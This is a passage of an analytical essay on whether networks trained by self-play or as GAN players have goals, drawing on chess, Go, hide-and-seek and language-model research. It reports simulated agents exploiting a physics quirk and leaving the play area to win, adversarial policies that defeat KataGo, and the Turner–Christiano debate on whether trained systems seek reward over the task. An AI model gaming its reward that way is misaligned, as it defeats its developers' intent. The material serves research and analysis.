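Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in over a billion games between people on two online chess servers. A count of the cycles and a second measure based on equilibria both showed that cycles are most common at middling ratings, around where most players are, and become rarer toward the top and the bottom. This fits an earlier hypothesis that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. If the shape also holds for networks, self-play should have the most trouble with cycles partway through training and less as it nears the best play.

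There is some evidence that networks do have this trouble. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found cycles among the saved versions of a network trained by self-play on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They then built a program that trains against a weighted mixture of earlier networks. It won more than 85 percent of its games against a standard AlphaZero-style program.

They also trained a new opponent to beat each program, to measure how easily it could be exploited. These opponents won 25.53 percent of their games against the AlphaZero-style program and 8.41 percent against theirs. The opponents only approximated the best possible ones, so the programs' true weaknesses may be larger. They also ran the AlphaZero-style program themselves, and it might have done better with more resources.

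AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, showed no obvious sign of cycling. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that it learned smoothly over three days and 4.9 million games, without the oscillations or forgetting suggested in earlier work. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A smoothly rising rating is weak evidence against cycling, because Elo gives each version a single number and so cannot represent cycles. The ratings of older programs also had to include results against human players, since ratings based only on self-play come out unrealistically high. The 100–0 result is better evidence because the opponent was not part of the training.

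These results suggest that self-play in Go and chess mostly makes players stronger, with some cycling among strategies. DeepMind (2017) described the training loop as producing "ever stronger versions of AlphaGo Zero", which seems about right for Go but would be wrong for self-play in general.

### Where the process ends, and whether selection gives it an objective

To guard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new version won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it. The program ran this test after every 1,000 training steps. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50 percent to avoid promoting a network by luck, though a new network exactly as strong as the current best would still pass about 2 percent of the time.

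In a transitive game, this gate comes close to being an objective, since each champion must be better than the last. The champion's strength never falls, even after bad training steps, unless a weaker challenger wins by luck. But a transitive game already has an objective, and the gate only makes progress toward it more reliable.

In a cyclic game the gate doesn't help. Suppose the probability of winning the disc game is one half plus the score, and the disc is just small enough to keep that probability between 0 and 1. A challenger at the edge that is 12 degrees further round than the champion wins 60.4 percent of the games and will almost certainly pass the test. After thirty such promotions, the champion is back where it started, even though each promotion was fair.

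The problem is that the gate compares each network only with its predecessor, so the standard changes with each new champion. If the gate instead used a fixed panel of opponents, the average loss against that panel would be a function that the developers chose beforehand, and the champion's loss would fall with each promotion, again apart from luck. Selection can therefore give the process an objective that its updates lack. But that objective would measure only play against the panel, and a network could do well by it while losing badly to other opponents.

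AlphaZero dropped the gate, so its latest network always plays the training games. This seems to have done no harm, since Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. But AlphaZero also used larger batches of data and differed in other ways, so the match does not show what the gate contributed.

The search may matter more than the gate, since it supplies the moves that both programs' networks learn to imitate. In chess or Go, where both players see the whole board, a search through every possible continuation would find perfect play from any position, whatever network guided it. The training targets would then be fixed, and the loss would be an ordinary objective, much as a perfect discriminator turns the generator's loss into a fixed distance. A real search is far smaller. AlphaGo Zero's ran 1,600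 simulated continuations per move, so its targets still depended on the network and changed with it. It isn't known how close a search of that size comes to making the targets fixed.

Neither program has a rule for when training is finished. AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days in one run and forty in another. Self-play would have continued as long as the developers kept paying for the computers.

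### Language models that play both sides

Self-play with language models usually includes something from outside the game, such as human answers or a program that checks solutions. How far this gives the joint training process an objective depends on whether it sets a standard that stays the same throughout training.

Self-play fine-tuning takes its outside input from a set of questions with answers written by people. The model from the previous round also answers each question. Training then makes the human answer more likely, and the generated one less likely, than they were in the previous round. The new model writes the generated answers for the next round. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the same kind of game as a GAN, played between the model and an implicit judge. The judge is built from the model and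 its earlier version, and its role is to distinguish human answers from generated ones. At equilibrium, the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, so the judge can't tell them apart.

Li and colleagues also work out that SPIN, a well-known method of this kind, reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the human answers and the model's. Other versions reduce other distances. Because the human data stay the same from round to round, the process does have an objective, which one can state beforehand.

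The result assumes that the model can match the human answers exactly, and the convergence proof applies to an average over the models from all rounds, not to the last model. The method also trains the model to imitate human answers rather than to produce the best ones. Li and colleagues point out that a generated answer is sometimes as good as the human one or better, but the method still treats it as worse.

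Other methods replace the human answers with a judge that compares two of the model's own answers and picks the better one. Even if the judge's preferences never change, they can form a cycle. Suppose the judge is a panel of three people who rank answers A, B and C. If their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that keeps moving toward whatever beats its current answer would then cycle through all three, as in rock-paper-scissors. A judge that graded each answer separately would prevent this.

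Nie and colleagues removed the competition. Their model proposes a strategy for each side of a game, and a program calculates how much each side could gain by switching to its best reply. The total gain is zero only at an equilibrium. For any given game, this total is a fixed loss that a single learner reduces, so the design avoids cycling. After training on games with two or three options per side, the model found a near-equilibrium in 37 percent of games with five options, averaged over three runs, compared with 2 percent before training. The score counts the best of four attempts, and individual runs ranged from 14 to 58 percent. Training the model to copy exact solutions from a solver worked better, at 61 percent. The approach needs a program that can calculate the best reply, which is easy for a small table of payoffs but infeasible for chess.

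In another group of methods, one model both sets tasks and solves them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) does this for computer programs in the language Rust. A formal verifier, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, decides whether each solution is correct. The verifier never changes, so the solver has a fixed standard for each task that it cannot cheat. But the model also chooses the tasks, and the method favors those of suitable difficulty, so the solver's failure rate may stay level throughout training while the tasks get harder. The verifier therefore supplies an objective for each task but not for the training process as a whole, which would also need a fixed set of tasks, such as a separate test not used in training.

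*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses no independent checker for problems where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Instead, the model answers each of its own questions several times and treats the most common answer as correct. The same parameters are used for asking and answering, so both the questions and the standard change as the model does. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would meet this standard. The method still helped in the experiments, where a small model scored 94.8 and 60.0 percent on two sets of test problems, against 82.6 and 55.3 percent when training rewarded only the correct format. Presumably the majority answer was right often enough because the model already knew something about the subject before self-play began.

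## From a player's loss to a player's goal

Each player's updates reduce its own loss, at least while the other players stay fixed. According to Premise 2, this is enough for the player to have a goal. But many things reduce a loss in this sense, including some that nobody would say have a goal, so the premise is harder to accept than it sounds when the player is a network learning chess.

### A loss for anything that moves

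In their work on smooth markets, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any process that changes a list of numbers continuously, by a fixed rule, is the joint training of some set of players. The proof takes one line. Give every number wᵢ a player of its own, write uᵢ(w) for the speed at which the process changes that number, and let the player's loss be

ℓᵢ(w) = −∫ uᵢ(w₁, …, x, …, wₙ) dx,

where x stands in the i-th place and runs from 0 to wᵢ. The slope of this loss in wᵢ is −uᵢ, so a player that goes downhill on it in infinitely small steps changes wᵢ at exactly the speed uᵢ.

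A frictionless pendulum can be described by its angle a from the vertical and the speed b at which that angle changes. In suitable units, a changes at the rate b, and b changes at the rate −sin a because gravity pulls the weight back toward the bottom. The construction assigns the loss −ab to the angle and the loss b sin a to the speed. The slope of −ab in a is −b, and the slope of b sin a in b is sin a, so two players going downhill on these losses reproduce the swing exactly. For small swings, sin a is nearly equal to a, so the game is nearly the circling game from the discussion of premise 1, run in the opposite direction.

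Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at an angle of 1 radian. When it has swung down to an angle of 0.5, its speed is −0.82. With the speed fixed there, the loss for the angle a is 0.82a. With the angle fixed at 0.5, the loss for the speed b is 0.48b. Each loss falls without limit as its variable decreases. Once the weight passes the bottom, the speed's loss instead falls as the speed increases. Nobody would conclude from these losses that a pendulum's angle has a goal.

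The pendulum also satisfies premise 1 on both readings. The cross derivatives are 1 and −cos a, which differ unless the pendulum points straight up. After a full swing the pendulum is back where it started, so no function of its state can have decreased throughout the swing. If the argument were sound as it stands, a pendulum's angle and speed would have goals while the pendulum had none.

The constructed losses are not unique. Adding 5b² to the angle's loss changes its value but not its slope in a, so the swing stays the same. Losses in real GANs are not unique either. In the simplest version, the generator's loss contains a term that depends only on the discriminator's scores for real images. The generator cannot affect that term, so removing it would not change training.

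Training software lets a programmer mark part of a formula as a constant when the program calculates slopes, even though its value changes from step to step. In a related result, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any smooth process can be generated from a single formula with such marks. For the pendulum, the formula is −a[b] + b sin[a], where the brackets mark the constants. So code that defines one "loss" for a whole system doesn't show that the system reduces it. AlphaZero's loss is defined in such code, which treats the search probabilities and the game result as constants.

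A defender of premise 2 can object that the construction works only because it gives every number its own player. A single number that moves continuously is always going downhill on some function, but a player with many parameters need not be. If one player controlled both the angle and the speed, no loss would produce the swing. So it is a nontrivial fact about a generator that one loss accounts for the movement of all its parameters. But this does not show that the generator has a goal, since a marble sinking slowly through a bowl of syrup also goes downhill in two directions at once on a single function, its height, and has no goal.

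A better reply is that someone wrote a GAN's losses before training, the training program computes gradients from them, and different losses would have produced different networks. The pendulum's losses only describe motion that happens anyway, so rewriting them would not change how it swings. I think this reply works, but it replaces premise 2 with the stronger claim that a player has a goal when its loss explains what it does.

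Similarly, Balduzzi and colleagues call an agent rational, relative to a given objective, if it chooses actions because it forecasts that they will lead to better outcomes. The forecast is the slope multiplied by the size of the step. For the toy network at the beginning of this report, with a slope of −8 and a step of 0.4, the forecast is that the loss will fall by 3.2 (it actually fell by 2.56). But the training program makes this forecast, not the network. So whether a player is rational depends on whether "player" means the network alone or the network together with the program that updates it. Below, "the frozen network" means the network after its updates have stopped, and "the player in training" means the network and its updates together.

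### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency based on usefulness. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises it using three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses its physical properties, the design stance uses how it is built to work, and the intentional stance uses beliefs and desires. A system counts as an agent, roughly, if the intentional stance is the most useful of the three.

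AlphaZero does well on this test. Someone who has never seen its parameters can predict that it will take an undefended queen, or give up its own queen for a forced checkmate, by assuming that it is trying to win. The alternative is to run the program, which isn't really a prediction. A pendulum fails the test because its equation of motion is simpler and more accurate than any account that gives it a goal.

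A frozen generator is a weaker case. If we know that it turns random numbers into pictures like the ones in its training data, we can already predict that its next output will be another such picture. Adding that it is trying to pass its pictures off as real doesn't help us predict anything more, since it has no obstacle to get around and makes no second attempt. The frozen discriminator is similar. Supposing that it is trying to catch fakes may even mislead us, because we would then expect it to do well against an unfamiliar generator, and its training gives little reason to expect that.

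If a discriminator starts to reject faces with mismatched eyes, one can predict, without calculating any gradients, that later fakes will have better-matched eyes. Describing the generator as trying to fool the discriminator saves a lot of calculation here, so by Dennett's test there is a stronger case for attributing a goal to the player in training than to the network it produces.

One worry is that usefulness depends only on what a system does, so an accident might pass the test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to a formal relative of Dennett's view, which counts a system as an agent if assuming an objective shortens the description of its behaviour. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for the objective of stopping the water, so the formal version may wrongly count it as an agent. Dennett's own test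 seems to survive, because the sizes of the rock and the pipe already predict everything that the supposed desire does. But the example shows that a system can fit an objective without behaving as it does because of that objective.

### Would the player change if its outputs had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on that difference. They propose that a system is an agent if it would switch to another policy once its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three icy squares. Because the ice is slippery, the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70 percent of the time and going left 30 percent. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this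 from repeated trials, a mouse that is after cheese will start going left, whereas the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

A further test separates an agent's goals from its means. The mouse also responds to how slippery the ice is, but it would stop if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese. This shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

Whether something counts as an agent under this definition depends heavily on what one includes in the system. If a thermostat's heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion for reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not,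 because a frozen policy doesn't adapt. They did not apply the test to GANs or self-play, but the experiments are easy to imagine.

| Player | Change in the effect of its outputs | Player in training | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The discriminator gives high scores only to black-and-white images | Drifts toward black-and-white images | Produces the same images as before |
| Discriminator | The loss is small when fakes score high and real images low | Learns to reverse its scores | Gives the same scores as before |
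| Chess network | Being checkmated wins the game | Learns to get itself checkmated | Gives the same move probabilities as before |

The middle column describes successful training. If the discriminator confidently rejects everything the generator produces, the generator might not adapt at all, because its loss is nearly flat.

The same method can identify the generator's goal during training. If the developers replace the real photographs of cats with photographs of dogs but stop updating the discriminator, the generator will keep producing cats, because its updates depend on the real photographs only through the discriminator. If instead the discriminator gave every image the same score, the generator would stop adapting. So the generator's behaviour is directed at the discriminator's score, and resemblance to the real data matters only while the discriminator keeps learning to reward it.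 This supports Premise 2, since the player in training has the goal that its loss describes.

AlphaZero plays using a network and a search, and the search uses the rules to score any continuation that reaches the end of the game. If someone changed the rules so that the checkmated player won, and the search used the new rules, the program would adapt at once in positions close to the end. In the opening, where the search depends on the network's old predictions, it would keep playing ordinary chess. The program is therefore partly an agent on this definition, even with its parameters frozen. Something similar may apply to a language model that plays both sides of a game, since someone can tell it in its instructions that the rules have changed.

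The formal version of the definition also relies on conditions that joint training often doesn't meet. To guarantee that their method identifies the right agents, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent plays a best response in every situation, and they imagine measuring each policy after learning has settled. The GANs that Berard and colleagues examined violated the first condition even at their stable end points, where the generator could still have lowered its loss against a fixed discriminator. In the circling game, the policies never settle, so they can't be measured this way. The informal idea still applies, since we can see a player respond to a change even if its response isn't the best one, but the theorem doesn't cover these cases.

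The definition doesn't require us to attribute the goal of a player in training to its developers, though it counts a thermostat together with its designers. The training program adjusts the player without anyone stepping in, so there is still adaptation when the developers are left out. How to count several adapting networks that depend on each other is a separate question, discussed below with groups of learners.

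### How a loss can shape a player without becoming its aim

If the player in training is directed at its loss, the frozen network might have inherited that aim. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not expect this, because reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led up to it. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it puts trash in a can. The system is processing images of trash and cans when it earns the reward, so training strengthens the links between seeing trash and picking it up. If the system later works out that the button delivers the reward, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, because it never had a habit of seeking the button that training could strengthen.

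Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He answers the objection that training selects systems for getting high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place holds the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly don't act to maximise that. Turner adds that a similar lesson holds for updates from losses.

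The argument is persuasive when applied to these players. The third term of AlphaZero's loss penalises large parameters, so training keeps them small. It would be odd to say that the chess network aims to have small parameters, and no move on the board could make them small. If a generator always leaves a faint grid in its images, the discriminator could reduce its loss by detecting grids. Its loss would be equally low whether it had learned to detect fakes or grids, so we can't tell from the loss formula which it has learned. The frozen generator does not even face the choice that defines a reward optimizer, between a high score and a realistic image.

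The scope of Turner's argument is less certain. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to reinforcement learning that strengthens or weakens actions directly, without a learned model of the world. GANs and AlphaZero work differently. A GAN generator's update calculates exactly how each pixel should change to raise the discriminator's score, so the score is the target of the optimisation during training. Turner's point then concerns only what is inside the network when the updates stop. AlphaZero's search also optimises explicitly during play. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A chess program that searched every line to the end and picked its move by the result would certainly be an example. AlphaZero's short search, guided by a learned prediction of the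 result, is somewhere between that program and the frozen network.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour the first policy over time. Defenders of Turner's conclusion answer that a system never explores everything, and one that already values the task may avoid situations in which doing the task doesn't earn the most reward. Christiano replies that the system would learn to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

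I think Christiano's objection is weak for an image generator, which has no understanding of its training to exploit, but much stronger for language models in self-play, which learn about rewards and training from text before the games begin. In any case, Turner claims only that a reward need not become an aim, which is enough to show that "the network aims at this loss" doesn't follow from "training reduced this loss". Chris van Merwijk commented that the basic point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he co-wrote.

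*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a goal as a success metric from a goal as a target state, which is what behaviour is directed at. A player's loss is the success metric used in training. People keep learning all their lives, so learning and directed behaviour happen together in them, but after a network's training cut-off only the behaviour continues. Experiments are needed to find out whether a frozen network has a target state and, if so, which one.

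### Goals relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues doubt that such experiments can give an answer unless the observer first makes some choices. They start from a common account in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

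A generator illustrates all four. It originates its own pictures if its boundary includes the source of its random numbers, and otherwise merely responds to them. It produces different pictures for different inputs, which might count as adapting or might just show that it is a fixed function. Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically, because a constant loss makes every possible behaviour optimal and therefore fits any generator.

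Whether a system adapts can depend on the frame and still have a definite answer within each frame. A train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and both are facts. Likewise, once someone has said that the system includes the updates and has listed which variables count, experiments can test whether it adapts. As Abel and colleagues note, Kenton and colleagues accept that whether one finds an agent in a causal model depends on which variables the model includes. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also regard finding principles for choosing one as an open problem, and they mention predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett, as a candidate. I find "arbitrary" too strong, because some frames, such as one in which the rock tries to convince us that it is a rock, have no predictive use.

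Frame-dependence makes the argument about self-play harder to defend. Someone who wants to say that the players have goals will naturally choose a frame that includes their updates, and the same frame then has to apply to the joint process. It would be unfair to count the generator's learning as part of the generator and then use a stricter standard to deny that the joint process has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They say that, under the intentional stance, several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. On their view, a measurement shows how well a modelling framework fits the system and doesn't reveal a goal that exists independently of the framework.

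Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside networks. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other networks to tell from the raw parameters which task each had learned, and these did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the original networks had no distinct goals. Different parameters can carry out the same calculation, so the task is hard to identify from raw parameters, and a few test inputs would probably have revealed it. The result is better evidence for their narrower claim that many different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour.

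The most relevant difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard raise involves two mice that each choose a path while taking the other's choice into account. Self-play and GANs have exactly this structure. Standard causal diagrams of a single agent do not allow such loops, and the methods that do quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. But Kenton and colleagues permit loops between the policies in their diagrams, so the obstacle is mainly computational. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

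### Beating this opponent, or beating whoever is opposite

They also ask how finely to specify a goal. For example, does a mouse running toward cheese want that piece or any piece, and would it run after a replacement? The same question applies to a player in joint training. Its task stays the same throughout training if we describe it as "beat whoever is opposite," but changes at every step if we describe it as "beat this opponent."

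Both descriptions come from the same formula. The generator's loss is a function L(g, d) of its own parameters g and the discriminator's parameters d. As a function of both, it never changes. With d fixed at its current value, it becomes a function of g alone, and that function changes with each discriminator update. In the worked example at the beginning of this report, the discriminator's step alone raised the generator's loss.

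A single update cannot show whether the generator's goal is to beat the current discriminator in particular or whichever one it faces. The update uses only the slope against the current discriminator, which is the same under both descriptions. Swapping in a different discriminator does distinguish them, because the generator's next update responds to the new one. A player whose goal was to beat the old discriminator would have kept updating against it. So "whoever is opposite" better describes the goal of the player in training.

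But this goal is limited. A tennis professional who wants to win whatever match she is playing has a lasting goal, even though her opponents change. She also prepares for future opponents, for example by practising against left-handers because she will meet one next month. The generator's updates never accept a higher loss now in exchange for a lower one against a later discriminator, and nothing in them preserves its success against earlier ones. In the circling game, the updates push x down for half of each lap and up for the other half. Each update improves the player's result against the current y, but the loss xy averages zero over a lap, so the player gains nothing overall.

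The shifting description fails at the equilibrium of an ideal GAN. The discriminator outputs ½ for every input, so the generator's loss is 0.347 whatever it produces, and noise would do as well as perfect photographs. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case, a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so that random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. The goal of fooling the current discriminator therefore can't explain why the generator's images are good. They became good because the generator trained against past discriminators, and they stay good because the next discriminator would soon learn to reject noise.

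A generator trained to fool the current discriminator gets a lasting goal from this training only under special conditions. In the simplest GAN, fooling the current discriminator amounts to producing outputs that resemble the data if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step, but not if both players take small steps. Once training ends, developers usually discard the discriminator, and the frozen generator has no input through which any opponent could affect it.

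The chess network differs in that it continues to meet opponents after training. AlphaZero's network receives a position but no information about who the opponent is, so its goal can't be to beat one opponent in particular. The same network also suggests the other side's replies, both in training games and in search. Its goal, if it has one, may be best described as winning from the current position against a player much like itself. In a game where strength is a single number, this hardly differs from playing as well as possible, because the opponent's strength drops out of the update. In the disc game it differs a great deal, because the network ends up losing to versions it used to beat.

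This creates a problem for anyone who holds both premises 2 and 3. A player's loss need not fall over a whole run, just as the joint process need not reduce any function. In the MNIST runs of Foglia and colleagues, the generator's loss stayed roughly level while the images improved. If a process must reliably reduce one function to have a goal, a player whose target changes at every step seems to lack a goal for the same reason. The best reply is that one fixed formula, L(g, d), determines the player's every update, while the joint process in general has no such formula. That difference is real, but it shows only that the player has a fixed rule for responding to opponents, and most people mean more than that by a goal.

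## What trained players show about their goals

Experiments can test whether a frozen network directs its behaviour at some outcome, and most of the relevant ones use games. Researchers have observed how trained players handle a change in an opponent's strategy, and have looked inside the networks for signs of planning.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained teams of one to three simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a small physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Written as losses, the scores were −1 for every hider at each moment when all the hiders were out of sight and +1 when a seeker could see any of them, with the signs reversed for seekers. A player that left the play area received a loss of 10. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody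 scored. The losses had no term for boxes or ramps.

One network controlled the players on both teams, and its inputs included each player's team. So if the frozen network had goals, it had two opposite ones, and that input determined which one applied. Separate networks for each player went through the same strategies but needed more training.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. After 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding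 the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built.

Riding a box works because a quirk in the simulator lets players push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. Hiders also learned to run out of the play area while holding boxes as shields. The developers wanted neither behaviour, but both helped the players minimise their losses.

This is good evidence about the player in training. Whenever one team closed off the other's route to a low loss, the other found a new one, as one would expect of a player with the goal its loss describes. But the new strategies came from training updates over tens of millions of games. For most of the 75 million games after the first shelters appeared, the seekers had ramps available and did not use them to get in.

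The frozen policy still did more than repeat a fixed routine, because the simulator drew new walls, boxes and team sizes for every game and the hiders had to build a shelter from whatever was there. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variety, fewer stages of strategy appeared during training.

They also retrained the network on five new tasks and compared it with a network that started from random parameters and one that had trained to explore. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both on three tasks. But it learned slightly more slowly than the random network to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what hiders do in every game. If the network had represented an enclosed space as a goal, it should have had a head start on this task. The evidence against such a goal is weak, though, because the retraining began by resetting the network's last layer.

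### A Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo is a public Go program that is much stronger than any human and learns by self-play in nearly the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

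The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It beat KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it loses to human amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

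In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The old adversary soon lost almost every game, but more training restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was more training on ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

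| Go program under attack | Continuations searched per move | Adversary's wins | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in 2022, without the passing rule | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on more | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
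| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

From the third row on, the researchers retrained the adversary against the program it faced or a close relative. The defences worked well against adversaries that had not been retrained, and the version produced by the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train that version, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 continuations per move and only 4 percent at 4,096.

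Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. The adversary that exploits this won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 continuations per move. These results are from 2024, and newer versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

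The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may never explore some kinds of position. They inferred this by elimination and did not test it directly, and they acknowledge that the weakness may be one of deep learning in general.

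### Misjudgement or habit

KataGo may be trying to win these games and misjudging the ring, or it may have learned habits that won against copies of itself and have no general aim of winning.

KataGo's predictions suggest that it loses through misjudgement. In the games it loses, it typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring. A player that is sure of winning has no reason to defend, whatever it wants. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations to 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at ten million. One would expect this decline if KataGo's moves follow its estimate of the result and search improves the estimate.

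KataGo's early passing looks more like habit than pursuit of a goal. Without search, it passed when it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with, as adding up the points would have shown. Letting it search even eight continuations cut the same adversary's win rate from 99.9 to 15 percent, although an adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88 percent of games.

The failure of the defences also seems to favour habit. A human novice who hears about the ring once can guard against it in any form, whereas KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but lost to slightly different ones. This doesn't decide the matter, because it may be KataGo's judgement that is tied to particular shapes.

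Win rates cannot distinguish the two readings, because both predict that KataGo loses these games. A better test would use positions where the program's own estimate correctly ranks the winning move above a move that usually worked in self-play. A program that aims to win would choose the winning move, and a program that runs on habit would choose the familiar one. Ring positions are unsuitable for this test because KataGo's estimate is wrong until it is too late to save the stones.

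KataGo with a deep search has a goal largely by design, because the search, like AlphaZero's, favours moves with a high predicted result. Whether the network that suggests the moves also has a goal is an open question, and the best evidence on it comes from chess.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an AlphaZero-style chess program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off its search and studied the network that suggests moves. Even with a single pass per position, this network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess server Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores for each square.

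Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning move that Leela finds and a smaller network misses. In each solution, the player makes move 1, the opponent replies with move 2, and the player makes move 3.

In the first experiment, the researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the network's internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the right move became. Copying the square where move 3 would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it was enough on average to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the most influential of the squares with no special role would lower it only to about 37 percent.

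Next they looked for how this information reaches the decision about move 1. They found a component that often passes information from the square of move 3 to the square of move 1, and they erased that link, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, the damage was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent.

Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read move 3 from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of classifier was right only 15 percent of the time on a copy of the network with random parameters, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned.

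In the hard positions that Jenner and colleagues selected, the Leela network represents where it will move after the opponent's reply and uses this to choose its current move. One would expect this of a system that picks moves for what they lead to. The researchers followed one line of play, so they could not say whether Leela compares several.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good continuations, between which the network was evenly split. When he disturbed the square of move 3 in one continuation, the network often became more likely to start the other. He also found traces of move 5 and faint traces of move 7. The opponent's replies played no significant direct role, which is odd for a planner, though the network does seem to store them. Cruz could not tell whether this is true planning or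 sophisticated pattern matching.

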